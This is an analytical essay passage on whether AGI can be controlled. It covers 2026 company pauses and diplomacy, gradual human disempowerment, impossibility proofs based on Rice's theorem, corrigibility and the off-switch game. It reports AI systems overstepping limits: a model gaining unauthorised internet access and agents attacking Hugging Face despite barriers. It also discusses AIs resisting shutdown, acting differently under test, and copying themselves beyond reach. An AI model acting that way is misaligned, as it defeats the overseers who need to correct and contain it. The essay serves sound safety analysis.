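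Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay, concludes that in such a race "no participant can stop unilaterally". Yet two companies slowed down on their own that autumn. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to make later models more capable.

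UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during its pause and would make up some of the lost time. OpenAI says that its own pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for shared standards, because a company that slows down cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced the delay, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese version of the first article. But Anthropic also joined a major share index that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

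Each company thus controlled its own schedule, but doing so involved a sacrifice and did not give it control over the industry's pace. A report summarised by Fudan University likewise says that a laboratory falls behind its competitors if it pauses alone.

The companies also tried to act together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that every leading developer give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic adopted the first measure immediately. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But Elon Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back releases, according to Outlook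 India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Competitors who agree to slow down may also break antitrust laws, so Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination need government support.

### Governments in 2026

President Donald Trump refused to slow AI down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

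A government's refusal to slow AI shows that it does not want to, not that it couldn't. A determinist could reply that competition will make every government refuse. The ozone negotiations are a reason to doubt this. In 1987 Donald Hodel, a member of President Ronald Reagan's cabinet, reportedly suggested that Americans wear hats and sunglasses instead of joining a treaty on CFCs, and Reagan's government signed the Montreal Protocol a few months later. But no country expected CFCs to give it military superiority, so Reagan had less to lose by signing than a government would by agreeing to slow AI.

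Trump did accept weaker measures. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Amodei now wants laws that would let a regulator block dangerous models, but he still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they do not say who would enforce those limits.

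Internationally, governments have so far agreed only to talk. In late September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In mid-November, shortly before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet again, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (quoted in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

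Talks sometimes lead to action. A 1985 convention on the ozone layer committed countries to little beyond research and sharing information, but two years later the Montreal Protocol set limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. The 1992 climate convention also began with general promises, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60%.

AI may also leave societies less time to act. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, and industrialised countries took another nine years to stop producing CFCs. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. If a treaty took as long to follow that letter, it would come in 2036. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

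## How AI could weaken human influence over society

People have been able to steer technology partly because governments and companies need them. A government that ignores its citizens may lose their votes and taxes, and a company that ignores its workers may face a strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove much of this dependence. Companies and governments could replace people with AI one task at a time, with sensible reasons for each replacement, until people had little say in what happened to them. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a plot by machines to seize power.

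### Why institutions serve people

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems working for them in two ways: deliberately, for example by voting, and without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
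4. Institutions already gain from some things that are bad for people, and AI will help them do those things more effectively.
5. Institutions affect one another, so when one stops serving people, others may follow.
6. If enough of them do, people may become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues call deliberate influence explicit and unintended influence implicit. A shopper who boycotts a clothing company because it uses child labour exerts explicit influence. When she buys a coat just to keep warm, she exerts implicit influence by giving manufacturers a reason to make warm coats.

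Armies show how much implicit influence can matter. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed the next day. The men had no legal power to block the coup, but the plotters had nobody to replace them. A state's dependence on its soldiers can also lead to explicit rights. In 1971 the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight in Vietnam was old enough to vote.

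But dependence does not ensure good treatment. Slaveholders in the American South depended on the people they enslaved, yet used violence to make them work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions have done terrible things while relying on people. They claim only that this reliance has left people some influence, and that systems that fail to meet basic human needs eventually collapse.

### The economy

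In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. The economy thus consists largely of people producing things for other people. Customers can buy coffee because farmers, sailors and baristas work for pay, and can afford it mainly because they are paid for their own work.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still decides what to calculate. AI could make those decisions too, which might leave displaced workers with no new jobs to move into. Employers can copy an AI system far faster than they can train a person, and they pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. Even the expectation of automation could speed it up. A student who thinks AI will soon do all translation has less reason to study languages, so employers end up with fewer human translators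 to hire.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment from relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers earn 60 of them. If output grows to 1,000 while wages stay at 60, no worker is poorer, but the workers' share has fallen from 60% to 6%. Businesses then have much more reason to please whoever spends the other 940. Pascual Restrepo (2025) gets a similar result from a model in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In that model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, and labour's share of GDP approaches zero as computing power grows.

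In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford what they need. The owners of data centres might outbid farmers for land and households for electricity, making food and heating too expensive even as total output rose.

### Culture

Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which limits how harmful a successful idea can be. The Shakers, an American religious group who practised celibacy, had several thousand members in the 19th century and have only a handful today. AI systems could keep producing and spreading an idea no matter how much it harmed the people who lived by it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to replace people as artists and companions, and some of these systems may exploit people's psychological weaknesses.

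*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* counters that people would still be the audience. If they had most of the money, they could pay for films and companions that were good for them. They would also see which neighbours were doing well and copy them.

People get many of their preferences from their culture. A child who grows up with an AI companion that never disagrees may come to want the same from human friends. As an adult, she could choose freely between AI companions but still be guided by tastes she formed with the first one. People's power to choose is therefore a weaker safeguard of human influence than it looks, although some preferences, such as the wish not to die, are probably harder to change.

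### The state

A state that can fund itself by taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on taxing their wages. Oil-rich countries are a partial test of this idea. Saudi Arabia does not tax its citizens' wages, and it has no elected parliament. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and has remained one, so dependence on taxpayers is not the only thing that makes a state responsive. The test is only partial because both countries still need people to serve as soldiers, police officers and officials, and AI might replace those people too.

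Politicians could also keep their formal authority while losing their influence. They might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND describes three ways this could happen. AI might make decisions without people, join decision-making groups, or control the agenda by determining which options people see. For instance, a council might vote freely between three sites for a hospital without knowing that an AI system had left a better one off the list. Boudreaux proposes tracking trends such as how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide.

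People may eventually lose the ability to object to AI decisions. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that governments preoccupied with visible crises will take experts away from long-term work and rely on AI instead. Officials then get less practice at making hard decisions, which makes it more sensible to delegate the next one. In his simulation, human capacity falls too low to recover within 15 to 20 years. Measures such as formal procedures for contesting AI decisions delay this to 25 to 35 years but do not prevent it. The dates depend on the equations Sahoo chose, not on observations of real governments, so they are not a forecast. His more useful point is that a right of appeal only protects people if someone still understands the decision well enough to challenge it.

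### How each loss can cause others

People who lose their jobs could vote for a government that taxes AI companies and shares out the money. But the companies could spend some of their profits lobbying against the tax and persuading the public that it would do harm. If they succeeded, they would have more money for the next campaign, and their opponents would have less. A public used to leaving decisions to AI might also see little reason to object. Kulveit and colleagues think these connections make the process hard to stop, because every institution that might help the others is under pressure itself.

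The same connections between institutions could work in people's favour. A government that protected people's incomes would keep them important as customers, and companies that needed customers might support such a government. Because the connections could help or harm people, Kulveit and colleagues' argument also depends on the claim that competition will keep rewarding whoever replaces people with AI.

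### Why loyal AI may not prevent this

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes an imaginary hammer manufacturer whose owner can replace the workers with robots and the managers with AI agents. Suppose there are two such firms, and each can either keep people in charge or delegate its decisions to AI. The invented numbers in the table show how good each outcome is for one firm's owner.

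| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps people in charge | 3 | 1 |
| Firm delegates | 4 | 2 |

As in the race between AI companies, each firm does better by delegating, whatever its rival does. If each owner asks a perfectly loyal AI for advice, both AIs will recommend delegating, and both owners will get 2 instead of the 3 they would get if neither delegated, even though neither AI deceived or disobeyed anyone. An AGI can therefore be friendly in the sense of being obedient and still contribute to a result that is bad for humanity as a whole.

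The owners may be able to escape if they expect to compete for a long time. Suppose each keeps people in charge until the other delegates, and then delegates permanently. An owner who never delegates gets 3 every year, while one who delegates first gets 4 once and 2 every year after that. If p is the chance each year that the competition will last another year, the expected totals are

3/(1 − p) and 4 + 2p/(1 − p).

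The first is larger whenever p is more than ½, so two patient owners can both do better by keeping people in charge. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* predicts that the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies will cooperate in this way, with help from AI. But cooperation fails if delegating for one year lets a firm ruin its rival and collect 4 every year afterwards. Cooperation is also harder with hundreds of firms than with two, and harder still if nobody can see who has delegated.

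Whether competition weakens human influence depends largely on how much it costs to keep people in charge. An owner might let AI run the whole factory while keeping only the power to set the AI's goals and replace it. If keeping that power cost almost nothing, the owner could compete as well as a rival who had given up all control, and would not have to choose between control and competitiveness. But a firm that waits for its owner's approval may lose business to one that acts in seconds, and checking that an AI system is pursuing the owner's goals may remain expensive however good the system is. People who expect only a single, temporary cost tend to find gradual disempowerment much less plausible than those who expect the cost to last as long as competition does.

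The critic also thinks that people should hand many decisions to AI if it is well aligned and more competent than they are. A patient under anaesthetic, for example, is better off leaving every decision to the surgeon, but gets control back on waking up. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, the human survivors of a transition to AI are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it.

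### Deference in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude. They used Clio, an analysis tool designed to protect users' privacy, to rate the conversations. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

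They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about wildlife, or write a public comment for her that does not express her view. Losing a skill is not enough by itself, so people who use GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars do not count as disempowered.

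A transcript rarely shows what a user values or does next, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured whether a conversation could lead to distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, which they found in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which they treat as a risk factor for disempowerment. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged. A few users who sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

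Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations on which users gave feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over this period, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know why. New versions of Claude came out around then, but the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trained its AI to win approval might make it more disempowering without meaning to.

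The figures come from one company's product, with no comparison to other sources of advice. Friends and newspapers can also mislead people or push them towards decisions they regret, perhaps more often than one time in 1,000.

They are also only indirect evidence about institutions. A man who lets Claude write all his love letters can still vote, strike and pay taxes, so his government has as much reason to listen to him as before. People who think clearly and never use AI could still lose their influence if employers and armies no longer needed them. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link between individual AI use and institutions, which is that people who work with AI assistants may outcompete people who work alone. If the work they produce does not reflect their own values, less and less of the economy and culture will reflect human values. To test the argument about institutions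 more directly, researchers could track labour's share of income, the share of taxes that comes from wages, and how often officials reject an AI system's advice.

### Whether owners, voters and the law would keep their hold

Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own companies, land and computers. The critique *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that AI could invest this wealth for its owners, and that governments could tax any income AI systems earned for themselves. A few people might then hold nearly all the power, but not everyone would lose it. Its rough guess is that a future in which all humans lose power, even though AI is technically aligned, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

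But ownership depends on courts and police to enforce it. If wages disappear, people who rely on investments or state payments will have no other income if somebody takes these away. The essay *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* criticises economists for assuming that AGI will change some quantities but not the basic structure of society. A model like Restrepo's can show how much income the owners of computers would receive, but not whether anyone would still respect their ownership.

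In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who worked on both *Gradual Disempowerment* and *Who's in Charge?*, compares today's owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. He also notes that kings went from absolute power to being figureheads. The British tax authority still has "His Majesty's" in its name, although the king has no say in tax rates. But English kings lost power partly through force. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled from an invading army in 1688. Both cases are closer to a violent takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

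Voters and workers may also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out the social mechanisms that could interrupt it. In his view, they describe feedback that worsens the process but not feedback that restrains it, and they imagine disaster unfolding without serious opposition. He expects movements against AI and countermovements in its favour, countries adopting it at different speeds, and some people growing attached to it while others rebel against pressure to use it. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden upheaval that people's expectations of advanced AI might set off before it arrives.

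Resistance of this kind already happens. American dockworkers went on strike for three days in October 2024 and later won a contract that restricts automation in their ports. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect people who resist to lose out to people who don't. Conflict could also speed up delegation to AI, since a government that fears a war may give its weapons more autonomy to keep up with the enemy. The dockworkers succeeded because their employers needed them, but a strike at a fully automated port wouldn't interrupt its work. People may therefore do best to demand lasting legal protections while they can still withhold something others need.

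One can also doubt the argument's first step, that institutions serve people fairly well today. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that average citizens had almost no influence on policy independent of what rich people and organised interest groups wanted. But other researchers reanalysed the data and found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about nine questions in ten. When the two groups disagreed, each got its way roughly half the time. If institutions do serve people badly, people have less influence to lose to AI, but also weaker means of defending what they have. Their ability to understand complicated proposals may also be declining. The share of American adults with the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, although literacy is only a rough guide to how well people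 can take part in politics.

### Influence that people still have

Gradual disempowerment can be a real danger only if people now have some influence over the systems they belong to, because they cannot lose influence they do not have. Anyone who uses this danger to support the control argument therefore cannot also claim that humans, as mere components, never had any influence.

A defender could reply that people have had influence but never control. That is consistent with premise 2 but does not support premise 3, which requires that the larger system leave an AGI's designers no independent influence over its long-run conduct. The defender could instead restrict premise 3 to the future and claim that the system will determine what an AGI does once institutions no longer need people. This prediction depends on how strong competition will be, how much it will cost to keep people in charge,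 and what people do in the meantime. It may come true, but it does not follow from people being parts of a larger system.

Gradual disempowerment is a more serious problem for designers who hope to make AGI friendly just by giving it the right goals. The hammer makers' AIs had the goals their owners wanted. For the long-run effects to be good, people would also have to change what companies and governments gain by delegating to AI. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for preventing gradual disempowerment, but they propose ways to measure and protect human influence, which would be pointless if people had none.

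## Whether an AGI's behaviour can be guaranteed

The hammer makers' AIs did what their owners wanted, and the result was still bad. Designers have a more basic problem if they cannot be sure that an AGI will keep doing what they built it to do, and several authors claim to have proved that nobody can be. If no design can determine an AGI's long-run conduct, something else must, which makes premise 3 of the control argument easier to believe. Most of the proofs rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

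### Rice's theorem

According to Rice's theorem, no test can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it ever prints the letter X. The same goes for any other property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as whether a program is more than 100 lines long, which a computer can easily check.

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write a program P that runs H on P's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that P will stop, P runs for ever, and if H predicts that P will run for ever, P stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

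Now suppose someone had a test for whether a program is harmful. To find out whether some program X stops, they could write a new program that runs X in isolation and then opens the floodgates of a dam. The new program is harmful exactly when X stops, because if X runs for ever, the floodgates never open. Testing the new program would therefore show whether X stops. This would work for every X, so the test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

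The same method works for other properties. Suppose a program that never produces output lacks the property, and q is a program that has it. (If the silent program has the property, the argument uses a q that lacks it.) A new program that runs X and then q behaves like q if X stops, and like the silent program if X does not. So a test for the property would again reveal whether X stops.

Goldbach's conjecture shows how hard a single case can be. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Computers have found no exception up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture. Suppose X checks these numbers in order and stops if it finds an exception. Proving that the floodgates program is harmless would then prove Goldbach's conjecture.

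### From programs to AI

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this argument to a superintelligent machine in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), with a routine called HarmHumans in place of the floodgates. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input. They conclude that nobody can contain it, meaning that nobody can block it whenever it would harm people and let it act whenever it would not.

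But a machine that could run any program need not run the troublesome ones. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, yet we can know what it will do while it runs a calculator. This definition of containment also doesn't allow for caution. A guard who blocked every program that hadn't been proved harmless would stop the Goldbach program, perhaps unnecessarily, but would never let a harmful program through. Alfonseca and colleagues reply in effect that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for the problems people most want it to solve, such as epidemics and climate change. They may be right, but this is a practical judgment that does not follow from Rice's theorem.

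The 2025 preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* describes an AI agent that runs a program as part of its internal processing. The agent's answers settle down if the program stops and keep changing if it does not. No general method can tell whether any given program will stop, so none can tell whether any given agent's answers will settle down. The preprint concludes that steering an AI is impossible for the same reason. But people can steer things they cannot fully predict. A cyclist does not know when the next gust of wind will come, but stays on the road by correcting for each one. In the version published in *PNAS Nexus*, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) still claim to prove that misalignment is inevitable, but they also hope for "some degree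 of soft controllability".

Rice's theorem is proven, so it matters less than usual that some of these papers are preprints. Their weak point is the inference from the theorem to claims about AI.

### Proving one program safe

The main reply to these arguments is that an engineer only needs to build one program and prove that it is safe, not find a test that works for every program. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. They wrote about 8,700 lines of code in C, a language in which one can also write the Goldbach program, but they kept the design simple enough to verify. The proof took about 20 person-years and assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

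Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of "busy beavers", the very simple programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify them, but specific cases can still be settled. In 2016 experts believed that about 40 programs with five internal states would run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online group of amateur and professional mathematicians settled every five-state case, using several methods that each worked for some of the programs.

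Any trustworthy set of rules for approving programs must therefore reject some safe ones, as the title of the preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) suggests. This is not necessarily a problem for someone who wants only one safe AGI, as long as the rules approve a program that is capable enough.

*On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy's 2020 preprint, accepts this reply in theory. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who writes that our chances of controlling a superintelligent machine from outer space would be "roughly zero", but that fortunately this is not the task. Yampolskiy thinks we will face that task in practice. He notes that a leading AI conference attracts over 10,000 people and its safety workshop at most about 100, or 1%. If safety researchers are ten times as productive as the rest, their chance of building the first AGI is 10/(10 +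 99), or about 9%. He concludes that there is about a 91% chance that humanity will face an AGI that was not designed for safety from the start.

Attendance at a workshop is a poor guide to who will build an AGI, because a few companies do most of the work on the most capable models and can decide how much of that work goes into safety. The way developers make these models supports Yampolskiy better. They set a neural network's billions of numbers through training rather than by hand, adjusting them until the network performs well, and then have to find out what it has learned. This makes the network more like Russell's machine from outer space than like seL4. But developers chose this method, and Rice's theorem did not make it necessary.

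### Systems that rewrite themselves

Even if engineers proved an AGI safe, it might later rewrite itself into something unsafe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, extends Rice's theorem to argue that, under certain conditions, no test can tell for every program whether a rewrite will change its safety status. Let Φ be the rule by which a system rewrites itself, so that program x becomes program Φ(x). The paper assumes that what Φ(x) does depends only on what x does, which makes keeping the same safety status a property of x's behaviour. If Φ makes some safe program unsafe and leaves the silent program unsafe, some programs have this property and others lack it, so Rice's theorem rules out a test for it.

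Gumbau Mezquita concludes that people can certify a system as permanently safe only once it has stopped changing what it does, and that such a system is no longer general. This does not follow, because his theorem rules out only a test that works for every program. For example, a chess program could rewrite its strategy every night but be unable to alter a short routine that replaces any illegal move with a legal one. Its play could keep changing forever, and one could still prove that it will never make an illegal move. He accepts that his theorem does not apply to a system whose permitted rewrites are suitably restricted, though he thinks the system would lose some of its capacity to improve. An AGI might be much harder to restrict than a chess program, since it might persuade someone to remove the routine or build a copy without it.

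Gumbau Mezquita also doubts that one AGI could supervise another. He argues that the supervisor would have to be an AGI too in order to understand everything the first might do, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. But checking work is often easier than doing it. Someone who could never solve a difficult sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. Similarly, people could require an AGI to prove that each rewrite is safe, and a simple program could check the proof. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement, known as proof-carrying code, and objects that it would block safe changes whose proofs were too long or complicated. That is a reason to expect slower progress, but it doesn't show that an endless chain of supervisors would be needed.

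### Machines designed to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI so that the halting problem never arises. They accept that no test can determine whether an arbitrary AI is safe, so they would start with parts that engineers have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. They also want every AI system to stop after a limited number of steps.

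Many neural networks already meet this condition for a single answer, because they pass their input through a fixed number of layers. In principle, one could then test the network on every possible input. An input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, which is only 1,024 for 10 bits. But a message of 100 characters takes up about 800 bits, which gives more than 10²⁴⁰ possibilities, far too many to test in practice.

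Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter, a "judge" program that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless stock answer. The combined system never produces a rejected output, whatever the network inside it does. They admit that the main difficulty in practice is writing the judge, because an action that is good for humanity in the long run is harder to define than a legal chess move. A judge that examines one output at a time may also miss harm that builds up over several. It might approve ten small chemical purchases that are each innocent but together supply a bomb-maker.

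AI agents create a further difficulty because they use a network's answers to decide what to ask it next, and this loop may never end. One remedy is a counter that stops the agent after a set number of steps. Another is to give it a goal with a rising cost of time,

U = R − C(t),

where R is the value of the result and C(t) the cost of having run for time t. If no result is worth more than 100, and the cost starts at 1 and doubles every hour, it reaches 128 after seven hours, so the agent has no reason to run that long. But this works only if the agent really has the goal its designers intended, which is what they wanted to be sure of in the first place. The counter is safer because it works whatever the agent's goal is.

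Gumbau Mezquita grants that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system. But he argues that an AGI that rewrites itself could become any of infinitely many finite systems, and a safety guarantee would have to cover them all. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no general method can determine whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. He adds that even one finite system may be too large to check, just as chess has a finite number of positions but too many for anyone to examine.

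The rejoinder succeeds against exhaustive checking but not against proof. Programmers have proved that certain sorting procedures put lists of every length in order, although nobody could test infinitely many lengths. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that would settle every such statement, just as Rice's theorem rules out a test for every program. A different weakness of Melo and colleagues' approach is that stopping a program does not undo what it has done. An AI could order the release of a virus and then halt on schedule. They acknowledge that halting makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned but does not make the system aligned.

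These proofs do not depend on anyone being part of a larger system. They would also apply to a program that a hermit wrote for an offline computer. So they cannot show that the larger system settles an AGI's conduct, as premise 3 requires. An AGI could also be safe because of its design even if no one could prove that it was safe.

### Proof and evidence

Nobody knows how to prove that an AGI would be friendly. The seL4 proof shows that a program meets an exact specification, but there is no exact specification of "good for humans". Even with one, a proof of friendliness would need a correct model of how people and the rest of the world respond to the AGI. That model would have to include the physical effects of the AGI's machinery, which the next section discusses.

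People trust many things without this kind of proof. Engineers calculate the loads on a bridge, test its materials and add a margin for error. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000, it swayed alarmingly as crowds walked across. The engineers had not foreseen how much pedestrians would add to the sway by adjusting their steps to it. They closed the bridge after two days, fitted dampers and reopened it in 2002.

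A medical trial that finds no serious side effects can show that they are uncommon, but it can't rule them out. Suppose that 3,000 patients take a new medicine and none suffers a serious side effect. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the trial is good evidence that the rate is lower. But if the true rate were one in 10,000, the trial would miss the problem about 74% of the time, and doctors would have to discover it after the medicine went on sale. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its launch, because it increased the risk of heart attacks.

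Tests of an AGI would be weaker evidence than this. The calculation assumes that future patients resemble those in the trial, but an AGI may meet situations unlike any in its tests. It may also behave differently when it can tell that people are testing it. Gumbau Mezquita describes a series of systems, each of which passes every test so far but would fail the next. He argues that a perfect record cannot rule out such a series, though he does not claim that one is likely.

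The more important difference is that people could repair the bridge and withdraw the medicine, but if an AGI killed everyone or took permanent control, nobody could correct the mistake. Yampolskiy concludes that where humanity's existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". But safety from extinction also comes in degrees, because a one in a million chance of extinction is much better than a one in ten chance, and Premise 4 requires control to be reliable rather than certain.

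Still, long-run reliability is a demanding standard. A 1% chance of disaster each year becomes about a 63% chance over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). To keep the risk over a century below 1%, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 10,000. But if the yearly risk starts at 1% and people can learn enough from small failures to halve it every year, the total risk never reaches 2%, however long the AGI runs.

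### Corrigibility

A system is corrigible if it accepts correction, which includes letting people change its goals or switch it off, and not deceiving them to avoid it. A corrigible AGI could start with flaws and still turn out well, so its designers would not have to settle its long-run conduct in advance.

Corrigibility is difficult because almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose an AGI expects 10 points for finishing its task and none if someone presses its off switch. It gains by disabling the switch. If its designers award 15 points for being switched off, it gains by pressing the switch or frightening someone into pressing it. If they award exactly 10, it has no reason to interfere, but also no reason to repair a broken switch or to install one in the machines it builds. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examined proposals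 of this kind and found none that met all the paper's requirements.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, took a different approach, in which the machine wants what a person wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose that it has a plan with a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is

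0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the machine waits and the person knows whether the plan is good, they will allow a good plan and stop a bad one. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the machine does better by leaving the switch alone.

The result depends on how much the machine trusts the person's judgment. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is less than 2 when e is above 40%. A machine that was already certain its plan was good would gain nothing by waiting. An AGI that came to understand people's interests better than they did might therefore stop deferring to them. This might not be bad for people if the AGI was right, but they could no longer correct it if it was wrong.

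Resistance to bad influence can also make a system harder to correct. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues staged ten debates on ethical topics, which produced 1,029 comments. Commercial chatbots rarely changed their positions when a human expert tried to provoke them. Openly available models changed theirs far more often when two other models provoked them. The comparison is loose because the two groups faced different opponents, but it suggests that the effects of the commercial developers' training lasted through a debate. The researchers note in their 2025 preprint that this stability would make a misaligned model harder to steer back.

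Corrigibility also requires people who are able and willing to make corrections. A company might leave a faulty AGI running because its rivals would overtake it during the repairs, or because its staff no longer understood the AGI well enough to notice the fault. Even if the design works perfectly, the larger system can therefore affect an AGI's conduct by influencing the people who could correct it, though they may still be able to resist.

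### Developers' control in 2026

Developers had only partial control of their most capable models in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face despite their training and the barriers around them. METR assessed the attack independently, so outsiders did not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account.

OpenAI could still stop models that it could not reliably keep within limits, as it showed when it paused training and evaluation in September. Being able to stop a model is enough to correct a fault that someone notices in time. But outsiders know mainly about the failures that companies or their victims detected and disclosed, which is one reason to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. A pause would also achieve little against a system that had already copied itself onto computers its developer could not reach.

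## The argument that machine ecosystems evolve away from human needs

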